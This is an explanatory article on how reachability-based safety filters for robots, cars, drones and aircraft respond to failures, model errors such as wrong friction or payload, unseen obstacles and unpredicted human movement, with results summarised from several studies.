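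Resilience also does not guarantee a quick recovery. In a model of a three-room office, Bouvier and Ornik let a worker override the controller by opening and closing one door and window. In the worst case, cooling the rooms to the target temperature took 2.6 times as long as it did without the override, and 4.7 times as long when the worker took over the central heating and cooling unit instead. Fuel can matter as much as time, and *Energetic Resilience of Linear Driftless Systems* (2024) derives an upper bound on the energy that the controller needs under the worst runaway input.

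The theory's more serious limitation for safety is that it considers only whether the system can reach a target, not which states it passes through on the way. The spacecraft with the runaway thruster meets all three conditions. Both eigenvalues are zero, and the remaining ±2 cm/s² controls the speed and, through it, the position. From 80 cm away at 20 cm/s, the spacecraft can eventually reach any target, but its path may pass through the station. Bouvier and Ornik leave the avoidance of dangerous states to future work. Reachability analysis can handle it by moving the runaway actuator from U to D and solving for the tube again. Shrinking U and enlarging D both lower V, so the old tube lies inside the new one.

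### The two-vehicle engine failure

The engine failure that Borquez and colleagues simulated is a case of weakening, in which U shrinks and D stays the same. A pursuer and an evader both move at a constant 0.75 metres per second, and they collide if they come within 0.25 metres of each other. The pursuer can turn at up to 3 radians per second in either direction. The evader can normally turn at up to 5, but the failure reduces this to 2.5.

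Halving the evader's maximum turn rate changes it from the more agile vehicle to the less agile one. A vehicle's tightest turning circle has a radius equal to its speed divided by its maximum turn rate. This radius is 25 cm for the pursuer. For the evader, it is 15 cm before the failure and 30 cm after it.

The engine fails while the evader is heading north, and recovers later. An evader whose filter keeps the old tube collides, while one whose filter switches at once to the tube for 2.5 narrowly escapes. The updated tube comes from a neural network trained in advance on a range of turn rates. (El-Kebir, Pirosmanishvili and Ornik take another route in *Online Guaranteed Reachable Set Approximation for Systems with Changed Dynamics* (2022), where they shrink or inflate a reachable set computed for the intact system.)

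The evader's escape depended on the repair as well as on updating the tube. The evader was already unsafe when the engine failed. If its turn rate had stayed at 2.5, a pursuer playing its best could have forced a collision whichever filter the evader used. The updated filter could only delay the collision for as long as possible, which in this case was long enough for the repair.

Where the evader ended up was also partly luck. While the engine is weak, the updated filter picks turns that keep the vehicles as far apart as the engine allows. It does not consider whether the resulting state will be safe once the engine recovers. In this encounter the turns led to a state that was, but in another they might not. A filter designed for temporary failures would have to include the possible repair time in the problem it solves.

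Borquez and colleagues acknowledge that their learned tubes come without formal guarantees, and they list hardware tests as future work.

### Flight envelopes of damaged aircraft

An aircraft's safe flight envelope is the set of flight conditions in which the crew or the autopilot can keep control. Flight manuals document it for the intact aircraft. TU Delft's *Flight Envelope Prediction & Damaged Aircraft Modelling* describes a research project motivated by the problem that structural damage can shrink the envelope by an unknown amount. A fault-tolerant controller may stabilise a damaged aircraft in the first seconds but then command it out of the smaller envelope, so that control is lost later.

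Researchers compute the envelope from the trim states, in which the aircraft can fly steadily because the forces and moments on it balance. They find the states from which it can return to trim within a few seconds, and the states it can reach from trim in the same time. The envelope is the overlap of these two sets. Both sets consist of states that engineers want to keep, so they shrink when controls weaken, while a tube around a failure set grows.

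In *On-Line Safe Flight Envelope Determination for Impaired Aircraft*, Lombaerts, Schuet and colleagues applied reachability analysis to a simulation model of a twin-engine airliner about the size of an Airbus A300. In one of their two cases, a jammed actuator holds the horizontal stabiliser, the adjustable tail surface that balances the aircraft in pitch, 8 degrees out of position. The elevators, hinged surfaces on the tail, must constantly counteract it, so they reach their 20-degree limit much sooner than usual. This lowers the highest speed for steady level flight from 135 m/s to 100 m/s.

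In the other case, Lombaerts and colleagues model ice on the wings as 20 per cent less lift and 20 per cent more drag. They also try a version in which the wing stalls at an angle of attack (its angle to the oncoming air) of 8 degrees instead of 14.5. Their analysis treats the angle of attack as a control input, so the lower stall angle is a loss of control authority. With all of these changes, the aircraft can't fly steadily below about 70 m/s, whereas without ice it can fly at about 53 m/s.

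The ice also limits how steeply the aircraft can turn. When an aircraft banks, only the vertical part of its lift supports its weight, so the steepest bank φ in level flight satisfies

cos φ = W / L_max

where W is the weight and L_max is the greatest lift available at that speed. The 20 per cent loss of lift alone, with the stall angle unchanged, has this effect:

| Airspeed | Steepest bank without ice | Steepest bank with ice |
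|---|---|---|
| 84 m/s | 66° | 60° |
| 75 m/s | 60° | 50° |
| 66 m/s | 49° | 35° |
| 59 m/s | 35° | about 0° |
| 53 m/s | about 0° | no steady flight |

Airliners don't normally bank more than 35 degrees, so at 84 m/s a crew would not notice the effect of ice. At 59 m/s, ice makes the aircraft stall in a turn that would otherwise be just possible. A pilot who relies on the usual limits has the same problem as a filter with an outdated safe set.

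Lombaerts and colleagues checked their envelopes with random simulations of a less simplified model of the same aircraft. They also showed the limits on cockpit displays in a NASA flight simulator and examined airline crews' awareness of the aircraft's state during difficult approaches. In *Design and Piloted Simulator Evaluation of Adaptive Safe Flight Envelope Protection Algorithm* (Lombaerts, Looye and colleagues, 2016), pilots used a simulator to evaluate a system that keeps the aircraft within an updated envelope.

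Structural damage can shrink the envelope much further. Nabi, Lombaerts and colleagues (2018), in *Effects of Structural Failure on the Safe Flight Envelope of Aircraft*, removed increasing parts of the vertical tail from a model of a Cessna Citation II, a small business jet. They assumed that the rudder loses effectiveness in proportion to the missing height of the tail. From a grid of 40,000 combinations of sideslip and yaw rate, they counted those from which the aircraft could return to trim within one second at Mach 0.4. There were 23,208 with 40 per cent of the tail gone and 15,306 with 60 per cent gone. The intact aircraft had 31,922 at Mach 0.35, and the number grows with speed, so losing 60 per cent of the tail removes more than half of these combinations.

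The trim states barely change over the same range of damage. A shorter tail weakens the rudder, but it also reduces the side force the rudder must balance, so the aircraft can hold almost the same sideslip angles as before. A pilot who tested the damaged aircraft in gentle, steady flight could therefore find little wrong with it, even though it could no longer recover from many of the disturbances an intact aircraft can.

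At about 50 per cent damage, the aircraft also becomes directionally unstable, so holding a given sideslip requires rudder in the opposite direction. This is a milder form of the crossed-wires problem, because a response stored for the intact aircraft can now have the wrong sign.

Nabi and colleagues also removed the whole tail, including the horizontal tail and its elevators. The reachable set for pitch angle, pitch rate and angle of attack then filled only 0.11 per cent of the grid. Even this is an overestimate, because the aircraft had so few true trim states that the researchers had to start from states in which it was still slowly accelerating or rotating.

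Neither group flew a damaged aircraft. Nabi and colleagues checked their sets by simulating random control inputs, and in one run an intact aircraft returned to trim only because its flaps and elevators changed position every tenth of a second. They conclude that many states in the computed sets can't be reached in practice, because a pilot couldn't fly the manoeuvre or it would exceed the aircraft's structural limits. The usable envelope is therefore smaller than the computed one, both before and after the damage.

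## Friction, load and wind that differ from the model

A vehicle with nothing broken can still move differently from its model, for example when a drone picks up a parcel, a car drives from dry road onto ice, or the wind gets stronger. Engineers can rarely predict such differences exactly, but they can often bound them, and a reachability analysis can use those bounds.

### Model error as a disturbance

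Fisac, Akametalu and colleagues (2017), in *A General Safety Framework for Learning-Based Control in Uncertain Robotic Systems*, write the true motion as

dx/dt = f(x, u, d(x))

Here f is the model and d(x) is its unknown error at state x, which the analysis treats like any other disturbance. The guarantee holds for the real vehicle despite this error, but only while the error stays inside the disturbance bound.

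At 20 m/s, the car from the earlier example that allows for 1 m/s² of lost braking starts to brake 28.6 metres from the wall. If the road lets it brake at 7.5 m/s², it stops with almost two metres to spare. If it can brake at only 6 m/s², it hits the wall at 7.6 m/s. A crash doesn't always follow when the guarantee no longer holds, because an error outside the bound may push the vehicle in a harmless direction.

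Fisac and colleagues prove that the bound only has to hold along one contour of the value function, V = α, with α between zero and the vehicle's present value. The vehicle can't reach lower values without crossing that contour. If the bound is correct everywhere on it, the safe controller can prevent the crossing, however wrong the model is at lower values. But an ordinary filter doesn't intervene until V = 0, which is too late if the model is right at some higher contour but wrong at zero.

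Fisac and colleagues produced this situation with a small quadrotor that was learning to follow a changing target height. They allowed for errors of up to 2 m/s² in its vertical acceleration, which was ample in still air. After about 45 seconds they switched on a fan on the floor, angled slightly upwards, so its effect grew as the drone descended. The drone's other controllers used extra power to keep it level and in place, which disturbed its vertical motion. With the fixed filter, the drone hit the ground repeatedly. When the filter also checked its model against measurements in flight, the drone stayed out of the disturbed air.

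Givens and colleagues measured how much model error a safety margin can tolerate. They trained filters for two pursuit problems with margins ε of 0, 0.02, 0.05 and 0.10, then made the pursuer faster and the evader slower by the same fraction M, without changing the filters' model. Each filter's collision rate stayed roughly the same until M reached about ε, then rose. The filter with no margin got worse almost as quickly as an ordinary DeepReach filter. The close match between M and ε depends on the speeds in these problems, since ε limits the error in the Hamiltonian and M is a fraction of a speed.

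### Wind and payload

Wind and payload affect a drone's equations in different places. AL-Sunni and colleagues model a drone that moves in a vertical plane. Leaving out air drag, its velocity follows

m dv_x/dt = T sin θ + w_x

m dv_y/dt = T cos θ − mg + w_y

where m is the mass, T the total thrust, θ the tilt and w the force of the wind. The wind adds the same acceleration, w/m, whatever the controller commands. It therefore fits the disturbance term well. (Herbert and colleagues instead add wind to the drone's velocity, as if the air carried it along, so a bound from one model can't be copied into the other.)

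A payload increases the mass m. Acceleration from the rotors is thrust divided by m, so the model's error grows with the commanded thrust. Suppose a level drone carries 30 per cent more mass than its model includes. With the rotors stopped, it falls exactly as the model predicts. At the thrust that should make it hover, it accelerates downwards at 2.3 m/s². At twice that thrust, it climbs with 4.5 m/s² less acceleration than predicted. An engineer who covers the payload with a fixed disturbance bound has to allow for 4.5 m/s² at every thrust, even with the rotors stopped, when the error is zero. Treating the payload as a loss of control authority avoids this unnecessary margin.

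AL-Sunni and colleagues simulated a drone with this extra mass, in a side wind that reversed direction at three heights. The drone had to descend through five 0.84-metre gaps between pairs of obstacles. With a control barrier filter whose model included neither wind nor payload, it avoided the obstacles from 12 of 26 random starting points and never reached its goal. With the true values in the model, it arrived safely from all 26. The filter's fallback may have caused some of these failures. When no command met the safety condition, the software applied the original command, which directed the drone straight at the goal without accounting for the obstacles.

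The comparison also included a robust filter with fixed worst-case bounds on wind and drag. With this filter, the drone never hit an obstacle, but only because it climbed out of the test area within 0.35 seconds and didn't come back.

The fixed model also did badly on a real drone. When the drone hovered beside an obstacle while a fan blew it sideways, it crashed after about eight seconds. When it flew past the obstacle to a goal, it crossed the safety limit in six of eight runs. A filter that estimated the wind in flight kept it outside the limit in all eight. A payload swinging on a rope also made the drone with the fixed model cross the limit.

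### Tyre friction

The coefficient of friction, μ, is the greatest force a tyre can exert along the road, divided by the load on the tyre. *Contingency Model Predictive Control for Automated Vehicles* (2019), which describes winter tests with a real car, gives values of 0.25 for snow and 0.10 for ice. It reports that a controller set for snow lost control when the car turned onto polished ice.

Friction first of all sets a ceiling on force. Zhou, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Online Constraint Optimization-Based Indirect-Adaptive Robust Control for Autonomous Vehicles with Unknown Friction*, use a standard tyre model in which braking and steering share this ceiling. If F_z is the load and F_x the braking force, the largest sideways force is

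F_max = √((μF_z)² − F_x²)

A small loss of friction can therefore remove a large part of the steering force. For a tyre that is braking with a force of 0.6 times its load, a 22 per cent drop in the friction coefficient, from 0.92 to 0.72, reduces the available steering force F_max by 43 per cent, from 0.70 to 0.40 times the load.

Friction also changes how the tyre responds below the ceiling. A tyre produces sideways force when it points in a slightly different direction from the one it travels in. The angle between the two is the slip angle α. In the model that Zhou and colleagues use, the size of the force can be written as

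F_y = F_max (1 − (1 − z)³), with z = C tan α / (3F_max)

where C is the tyre's stiffness. Once z reaches 1, the tyre slides and the force stays at F_max. For a tyre that isn't braking and whose stiffness per radian is 15 times its load, the formula gives these sideways forces, as multiples of the load:

| Slip angle | Friction 0.72 | Friction 0.92 | Friction 1.12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1° | 0.23 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
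| 4° | 0.62 | 0.70 | 0.76 |
| 10° | 0.72 | 0.92 | 1.11 |

Friction barely affects a car's motion in gentle driving, so a car can travel many kilometres with the wrong friction value in its model without any sign of the error. In a hard turn, the same steering angle produces a different turn if the friction is different. Beerwerth, Tischbein and Alrifaee (2026), in *Data-Driven Predictive Control for Autonomous Vehicle Racing under Varying Friction*, tested a controller that predicts a car's motion from earlier recordings. Its prediction errors were 2.2 to 3.4 times as large with recordings made at the wrong friction as with recordings made at the right one. Most of their simulated data came from driving that used over 70 per cent of the available grip.

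A planner that overestimates friction can call for more force than the tyres can supply. In *Traction Adaptive Motion Planning at the Limits of Handling* (2020), a car whose planner assumes a friction coefficient of 0.8 enters a slippery turn at 8 m/s, runs wide and comes to rest 15 metres outside its lane. The accuracy required depends on the controller. Zhou and colleagues cite experiments by Laurense and colleagues in which a conventional path-following controller, driving at the limit of grip, needed the friction coefficient to within about 2 per cent.

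### How much friction error a safety filter tolerates

Sahin and colleagues measured how well a filter based on Hamilton-Jacobi reachability tolerates errors in friction. Their learned value function takes a friction coefficient as an input, so they could deliberately supply the wrong one. They counted a run as a failure if the car's centre of gravity left the track at any time. They deliberately tuned the ordinary controller badly, so that the car left the track in every run without a filter.

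They simulated nine true friction values, from 0.52 to 1.32 in steps of 0.10, and paired each with the same nine assumed values. With 30 runs per pair, this made 2,430 runs. When the assumed value was correct, the car stayed on the track in every run. It also stayed on when the value was wrong by up to about 0.10, but failures rose steeply after that:

| True friction | Assumed friction | Runs that left the track |
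|---|---|---|
| 0.92 | 0.72 | 40% |
| 0.92 | 0.92 | 0% |
| 0.92 | 1.12 | 43% |
| 0.72 | 0.52 | 17% |
| 0.72 | 0.92 | 73% |

At a true friction of 0.92, errors of 0.30 raised the failure rate to about 90 per cent in both directions.

With 30 runs per pair, the difference between 40 and 43 per cent is one run, and 30 runs without a failure are compatible with a true failure rate of nearly 10 per cent. At 0.72, the difference between 22 failures and 5 is too large to be due to chance. On a road with little grip, overestimating friction is much more dangerous than underestimating it.

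Part of the reason may be that an error of 0.20 is proportionally larger when the true value is lower. A car can take a bend with a radius of 10 metres at 9.5 m/s if the friction is 0.92. At 0.72, the tightest circle it can drive at that speed has a radius of 12.8 metres, so it drifts towards the outer edge however well the filter steers.

The tolerance of 0.10 doesn't come from a proof. Sahin and colleagues' model includes a bounded disturbance to the car's rotation and sideways velocity, intended to cover effects it leaves out. This disturbance probably covers some friction error too, but the experiment doesn't isolate its effect.

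Another test used a value function computed only for a friction of 0.92, which is closer to what an engineer would have after a single analysis before deployment. The car left the track in every run at true frictions of 0.4 and 0.6, and in none at 0.92. With more grip than the analysis assumed, it left the track in 33 per cent of runs at 1.2, 57 per cent at 1.6 and 53 per cent at 2.0. On tracks that the value function had not seen in training, the failure rates at these three values were between 43 and 53 per cent. The filter's extra caution also slowed the car when it stayed on the track. At 2.0, successful runs averaged 17.2 m/s, compared with 19.2 m/s for a filter computed for the correct friction.

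### Why assuming too little friction also fails

The ordering argument holds for a car braking in a straight line, where a filter set for too little grip only stops the car early. On a race track, such a filter can also fail. Sahin and colleagues attribute this to commands that don't suit a car with more grip than the filter was set for.

In the sweep, the filter changed the command 92 per cent of the time at the lowest assumed friction and 60 per cent at the highest, so too little intervention can't explain the failures at cautious, low friction values. Sahin and colleagues did not test the mechanism further. The explanation below is inferred from their vehicle model and how their filter works.

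The most likely cause is that the car turns more sharply than the model predicts. At a slip angle of 10° and a friction coefficient of 0.72, the tyre in the table above should produce a sideways force of 0.72 times its load. If the coefficient is actually 0.92, the force is 28 per cent greater. If the filter steers the car away from the left edge, the car then heads for the right edge faster than predicted. The filter can correct this at its next step, but the steering takes time to respond. In the model of Sahin and colleagues, the front wheels need about 1.8 seconds to turn from one extreme to the other. At 13 m/s the car covers 23 metres in that time, and the test tracks are only 6.8 metres wide.

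The car's starting state may also matter, because the ordering argument applies only if the car starts inside the old safe set. Sahin and colleagues used the same starting states in every comparison, and a state from which a car can recover at a friction of 0.92 may lie outside the safe set for 0.62. From such a state, there may be no command that passes the filter's test. The filter then switches to a backup controller that uses only extreme commands, in this case ones learned for a slippery road.

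Some of the failures may also come from the learned value function. When the true friction was 1.2, the function computed only for 0.92 underestimated it by 0.28 and failed in 33 per cent of runs. In the sweep, where the value function covered a range of frictions, underestimating a true friction of 0.92 by 0.30 led to failure in about 90 per cent of runs. The second error is larger in proportion, but that doesn't fully explain the difference, because the first function failed in only 53 per cent of runs when the true friction was 2.0, more than twice the assumed value. Another filter with the same friction error could therefore have a higher or lower failure rate.

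An experiment by AL-Sunni and colleagues may support this on real hardware, but its results are hard to interpret. They drove a small race car with a fixed tyre model, and it left the track and crashed, which they attribute to the model being "overconservative". However, they had fitted the model to rubber tyres, and one of the crashes happened on plastic tyres, which are more slippery, so one would expect the model to overestimate the grip. The other crash happened on rubber tyres, which the model was designed for.

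### The full-scale car test

Sahin and colleagues also tested wrong friction values on a full-size electric passenger car. On a dry, paved oval course where they had identified the friction as 0.92, a professional driver tried to steer the car off the course while the filter opposed the attempts. Near the boundary of the safe set, the filter often reversed the driver's steering. The car reached 20.8 m/s and stayed on the course with assumed frictions of 0.80, 0.85, 0.92 and 1.00.

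These values were at most 0.12 too low and 0.08 too high. In simulation, the first failures at this friction occurred at assumed values of 0.72 and 1.12, but Sahin and colleagues did not test the real car with either value. The test agrees with the simulation in the range where both found no failures, but it can't show whether the real car starts to fail at the same values.

The true friction coefficient may also have been higher than 0.92. That value should limit the car to about 0.92 g, but the highest 1 per cent of the accelerations measured across the sessions were above 0.99 g. If the true coefficient was close to 1.0, the drive that assumed 1.00 did not test an overestimate, and the drive that assumed 0.80 tested a larger underestimate than intended. In three sessions with an autonomous driver, the measured acceleration limits differed from the model's by up to 3.2 m/s² in some directions.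 The car stayed on the course despite these errors, which suggests that the filter had some spare margin, but nobody measured how much.

The test also couldn't show how a wrong value changes the filter's behaviour. Two consecutive drives at 0.85 differed by 23 percentage points in how often the filter intervened, while the drives at 0.80 and 0.92 differed by only 4. Every session took place on dry pavement, so the test didn't cover overestimates on slippery roads, which did the most harm for a given error in the simulations.

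## New obstacles, moving targets and unexpected human behaviour

A car with good brakes on a dry road can still lose its safety guarantee, because part of the analysis describes things outside the car. The analysis represents obstacles in the failure set L. If a car driving at 20 m/s needs 25 metres to stop and a crate falls off a lorry 20 metres ahead, the car can't stop in time, but the stored V still measures the margin to the wall far beyond the crate.

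The behaviour of other moving agents is often modelled as a disturbance bounded by D, as the pursuer's is in Air3D. Suppose one car follows another, both travelling at 20 m/s. Under the assumption that both can brake at no more than 8 m/s², and ignoring reaction time, the follower can stop behind the leader from any gap. If the leader can brake at 10 m/s², it stops in 20 metres instead of 25, so the follower needs a gap of more than five metres.

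### Treating unseen space as an obstacle

A robot that enters a building without a map doesn't know the obstacle set L. *An Efficient Reachability-Based Framework for Provably Safe Autonomous Navigation in Unknown Environments* (Bajcsy, Bansal and colleagues, 2019) treats everything the sensors have not yet covered as an obstacle. The robot starts in a small area known to be free, and its first safe set contains the states from which it can stay inside that area indefinitely. As the robot moves, the software adds newly observed free space to the map and recomputes the safe set.

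The analysis counts unseen space as blocked, so new observations can only remove states from L. By the ordering argument, V can then only rise, so the old safe set lies inside the new one. Even an obstacle coming into view does not shrink the safe set. A late update therefore makes the robot overcautious but not unsafe.

This works only if obstacles stay where they are. If something can move into space that the map shows as free, L can grow again, and the old safe set may then contain false-positive states. The sensors must also measure everything within their range correctly, since the map would show an undetected glass door as free space. Bajcsy and colleagues leave moving obstacles and sensor errors to future work.

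The method also requires lower speeds. The braking car must always be able to stop within the distance it can see. With 25 metres of clear view, its limit is 20 m/s, and in fog that reduces the view to 10 metres, the limit is about 12.6 m/s. Allowing for moving obstacles lowers the limit further. If another vehicle could appear 25 metres away and approach at 10 m/s, the car would have to stay below about 12.4 m/s instead of 20. Even this lower limit ensures only that the car has stopped by the time the other vehicle reaches it.

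Bajcsy and colleagues simulated a small vehicle with two planners and two sensors, a laser scanner that covered three metres in every direction and a camera with a 60-degree view and a range of 20 metres. The vehicle avoided a hidden obstacle in every combination. The filter intervened more often with the camera, whose narrow view leaves more space unseen. In a simulated office building, a robot with a learned planner drove into a door that blocked most of its camera's view. With the filter, the robot turned on the spot to see more of the room and then went through the doorway.

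In a test with a real wheeled robot, the learned planner hit a chair without the filter and reached the goal with it. The researchers had mapped the room beforehand, because mapping it during the run was too slow and inaccurate. During the run, they revealed only the parts of the map within the camera's view. The premade map therefore supplied much of the accurate sensing that the guarantee requires, so the test couldn't show what happens without it.

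*Contingency-Aware Planning via Certified Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (2026) considers a robot that knows the locations of several safe regions from the start and detects obstacles once they come within sensor range. The paper assumes that no obstacle overlaps a safe region, so the robot has somewhere to retreat to as long as it can still reach one of these regions.

### Learned filters for unmapped surroundings

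In *One Filter to Deploy Them All*, Lin, Peng and Bansal (2024) trained a neural network to estimate V from a laser scan, so a four-legged robot doesn't have to solve the equation again when it detects an obstacle. They generated 1,000 random layouts with up to ten round obstacles each and solved the equation for each layout on a grid. The network learned to reproduce these solutions from the scan, the robot's position and heading, and a disturbance bound.

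Their model reduces the robot to a simple vehicle with a forward speed and a turn rate. Slipping feet and other effects the model leaves out count as disturbances. The robot estimates the disturbance bound as it walks by comparing its actual movement over two-second periods with the model's prediction. To allow for errors in the network, the filter intervenes when the estimated V falls to 0.49 metres instead of zero. This margin covers the network's overestimates in 99 per cent of the validation data.

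Unlike Bajcsy and colleagues, Lin and colleagues don't count unseen space as an obstacle. The scan doesn't show what is behind the nearest obstacles, so the network's estimate can miss a hazard there.

They tested three controllers in simulation, with 100 runs per setting. Each run had new obstacles, an unusual payload and an unusual floor friction. The table gives the number of runs that ended in a collision:

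| Controller | No filter | Full filter | Filter without disturbance estimate | Filter without 0.49 m margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast learned controller | 25 | 9 | 35 | 19 |
| Planner that avoids obstacles | 28 | 0 | 22 | 9 |
| Planner that ignores obstacles | 80 | 8 | 79 | 55 |

Without the disturbance estimate, the filter was nearly useless, even though it still received the laser scan. Knowing where the obstacles are doesn't help much if the robot doesn't move as the model predicts. The full filter also slowed the robot. With the obstacle-avoiding planner, the average speed in successful runs fell from 1.36 to 0.97 m/s.

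Lin and colleagues then ran a real Unitree Go1 robot through a maze with five controllers, ten times each. It collided in 31 of the 50 runs without the filter and in one with it. When they put an oil-soaked tarpaulin in front of the first obstacle, it collided in 48 runs without the filter and nine with it. With a rival filter designed for one controller, the robot collided in eight of ten runs on the tarpaulin, compared with one of ten with theirs. They say the remaining collisions could be due to errors in the network or to disturbances that exceed the estimated bound, which takes time to adjust to new conditions.

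There is less evidence on moving obstacles. In one demonstration, a person put a box in front of the robot moving at about 2 m/s, and the robot slowed down and avoided the box. But the training solutions all assume that obstacles stand still, so an object that keeps approaching could hit the robot from a state the filter labels safe.

The full filter was too cautious in narrow corridors, so Lin and colleagues removed the 0.49-metre margin there and discarded laser readings from outside a 90-degree cone in front of the robot. The corridor demonstrations succeeded, but without the margin that had prevented many collisions in simulation.

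Derajić (2026), in *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation*, ensures that the network, however inaccurate, can't label a state inside a detected obstacle as safe. Since V never exceeds the present distance to failure l, Derajić writes V as l minus a non-negative correction. Derajić computes l directly from the detected obstacles and trains the network to supply only the correction. The network can still make the correction too small, and so label a state as safe when the robot is moving too fast to stop.

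Derajić tested such filters in simulation and on real ground and flying robots. The filters avoided collisions better than methods that use only distance or hand-designed safety functions, particularly when obstacles moved.

### A landing pad that drifts

The analysis can also describe a set that the system should reach. Borquez and colleagues simulated a rocket landing on a floating pad that ocean currents can push sideways. The pad's backward reachable tube contains the states from which the rocket can land, so the rocket should stay inside the tube. The analysis now assumes that the control steers the rocket toward the pad and that any disturbance works against the landing.

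This reverses which errors are dangerous. If the computed tube is too large around an obstacle, the filter intervenes too early, but if it is too large around a pad, it includes states from which the rocket will miss. An engineer who is unsure of the boundary should therefore draw an obstacle larger and a pad smaller.

In the simulation, the pad is four rocket lengths wide and can drift by two rocket lengths in either direction. The rocket missed the pad when its controller used the tube for the pad's original position, but landed when the controller kept looking up the tube for the current position and adjusted the sideways thrust as the pad moved.

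The ordering argument doesn't apply to this kind of change, because a drifting pad moves L without making it larger or smaller. The rocket can no longer land from some states, but it can now land from others. A cautious fixed target, containing only the points that the pad covers in every possible position, wouldn't help either. Those points all lie on the centre line of the pad's original position, so the rocket would have almost nothing to aim at.

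Borquez and colleagues show one trajectory for each controller. Every lookup treats the pad as stationary, so even the controller that lands has no guarantee if the pad moves at the last moment. The target set specifies only a position, so the result doesn't show whether the rocket would touch down slowly and upright.

### Predicting where people will go

The most cautious way to deal with a person is to treat every place they could reach as unsafe. Someone who walks at 1 m/s could be anywhere within three metres after three seconds. In the running example from *Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions* (Fisac, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2018), a small quadcopter shares a room 3.66 metres square with a walking person. The quadcopter's top speed is 0.25 m/s in each direction, and it must not fly above the person at any height. A person who wanted to catch it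 always could, so a worst-case analysis would leave no safe state in the room.

Robots therefore often predict people's movements from a model of what they want, such as to walk to a door. A common model makes the probability of an action u proportional to

exp(β Q(x, u))

where Q measures how well the action serves the assumed goal. If β is zero, every action is equally likely. If β is large, the person almost always takes the best action. Researchers have traditionally interpreted β as the person's rationality. Fisac and colleagues interpret it as confidence in the model, because a person who appears irrational may just have a goal that the model leaves out.

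The robot updates its belief about β with Bayes' rule each time it observes a movement. Suppose the person can step in eight directions. With high confidence, the model gives the step towards the door a probability of 90 per cent and divides the rest equally among the other seven. With low confidence, all eight are equally likely. Each step towards the door multiplies the odds of high confidence by 7.2, and each step in another direction divides them by 8.75.

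Seven steps towards the door raise the odds of high confidence from even to a million to one. If the person then turns aside, low confidence becomes more likely only after another seven steps, or 3.5 seconds at two observations per second. To prevent this delay, Fisac and colleagues let the belief drift back towards equal weights between observations, so that old evidence gradually counts for less. If a tenth of the weight returns to an even split each time, low confidence becomes more likely after two steps aside.

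The predicted region is too narrow until the robot's confidence in its model falls. L then leaves out places where the person may soon be, and V is too high nearby. Fisac and colleagues give the example of a person who walks round an obstacle the robot doesn't know about, such as a coffee spill. A quadcopter with fixed confidence in its model comes dangerously close to the person. If it updates its confidence, the predicted region spreads out and the quadcopter plans a path that stays farther from the person.

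The resulting guarantee is only probabilistic. Fisac and colleagues use a worst-case bound for the quadcopter's deviation from its path, but for the person they require only that the predicted probability of a collision stays below 1 per cent. That probability comes from the model whose accuracy is in doubt.

Borquez and colleagues simulated a similar detour using reachable sets. They took the range of walking directions that contained 95 per cent of the probability and computed the region the person could reach within that range. When the person swerved to avoid an obstacle missing from the robot's map, confidence fell and the region grew. The robot then left its planned path and avoided both the person and the obstacle.

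*Online Update of Safety Assurances Using Confidence-Based Predictions* (Nakamura and Bansal, 2022) applies the idea to traffic. A neural network predicts a normal distribution for another driver's acceleration and steering. When the driver does something to which the network gave a low probability, confidence in the prediction drops from 1 towards a minimum of 0.03, and the software divides the variance by the confidence. At the minimum, the standard deviation is 5.8 times the original.

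They tested this on two scenes from a collection of recorded traffic. In both, an autonomous car approaches a junction at 21 m/s. It can brake at up to 10 m/s², so it has to start braking at least 22 metres before the stop line. The table shows how far from the line it detected a possible collision:

| What the other driver does | Fixed confidence | Updated confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Makes a U-turn from the right-hand lane | 10.5 m | 52.5 m |
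| Drives past a stop sign | 5.8 m | 47.8 m |

With fixed confidence, the car braked as hard as it could and crashed in both scenes. In the U-turn scene, the warning came about half a second too late. With updated confidence, the car stopped before the line using less than half of its maximum braking. In the stop-sign scene, the network had predicted that the other driver would wait because the surrounding cars were waiting.

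Nakamura and Bansal chose two unusual scenes in which they expected the network to predict badly, and they tuned the minimum confidence by hand on those same scenes. They don't report how often the wider predictions would make the car brake unnecessarily in ordinary traffic.

The predicted region is also far from a worst case. For each control, it uses only the central 7.5 per cent of the probability. At minimum confidence the range is wider, but it still covers only about 41 per cent of the network's original distribution. The region partly compensates by including the case where a driver holds an extreme value in the range for the whole three-second horizon, but a driver who brakes or steers more sharply than the range allows can still leave the region.

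These weaker guarantees can be worth accepting because a robot that plans for the worst case may never complete its task. Bajcsy's lecture slides, *Updating Safety Online*, show a test on real traffic data in which a robot car tries to merge. The car gives up when it uses worst-case predictions but completes the merge with confidence-based ones.

Lu, Bui and colleagues (2026) point out in *Fast Confidence-Aware Human Prediction via Hardware-accelerated Bayesian Inference for Safe Robot Navigation* that robots in earlier demonstrations had to move slowly because predicting people's movements took so long. Their software runs on a graphics processor and updates its predictions 125 times a second, about 300 times as fast as equivalent methods on an ordinary processor. They used it to steer a real robot among several people with different goals. Faster computing shortens the delay after a person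 changes course, but the robot must still observe enough of the new movement to lower its confidence in the old prediction.

### Constraints that people add during use

A robot can't detect some constraints from shape alone. Its map may show a rug as ordinary floor, although the owner doesn't want the robot to drive over it. *Updating Robot Safety Representations Online from Natural Language Feedback* (Santos, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes a way for people to add such constraints in words while the robot is running. A vision-language model, a neural network trained on images and text, finds the named object in the camera image. The software then projects the object's outline onto the floor, adds that area to L and recomputes the safe set, starting from the previous solution.

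Telling a robot to avoid an area that its map shows as free is a safety-decreasing change, so a slow update can be dangerous. Santos and colleagues tested this delay in a simulated home, where one update took three seconds. At 6, 9 or 12 seconds after the robot set off, they told it to avoid a floor mat and weights. It avoided the area when the instruction came at 6 or 9 seconds. At 12 seconds it was already too close, and the filter could only steer it out as quickly as possible.

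The wording of an instruction affects how much of the floor the software treats as forbidden. When Santos and colleagues asked the robot to avoid the "floormat and weights", the software inferred an area 0.83 times the size of the true one, so it left out at least 17 per cent of the forbidden floor. The missing floor was mostly far from the robot, because the software ignores distant parts of the image, and they found that the omission had little effect on the robot's path. When they called the same place an "exercise station", the inferred area was about four times too large and took up most of the room. The filter protects whatever area the software infers, even if the speaker meant a different one.

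They also compared robots with and without the filter, and with and without the spoken instruction, in two simulated homes. Only the robot with the filter and the instruction avoided both the furniture and the forbidden area. When the planner received the instruction but there was no filter, the robot hit an obstacle in one home and drove over the rug in the other.

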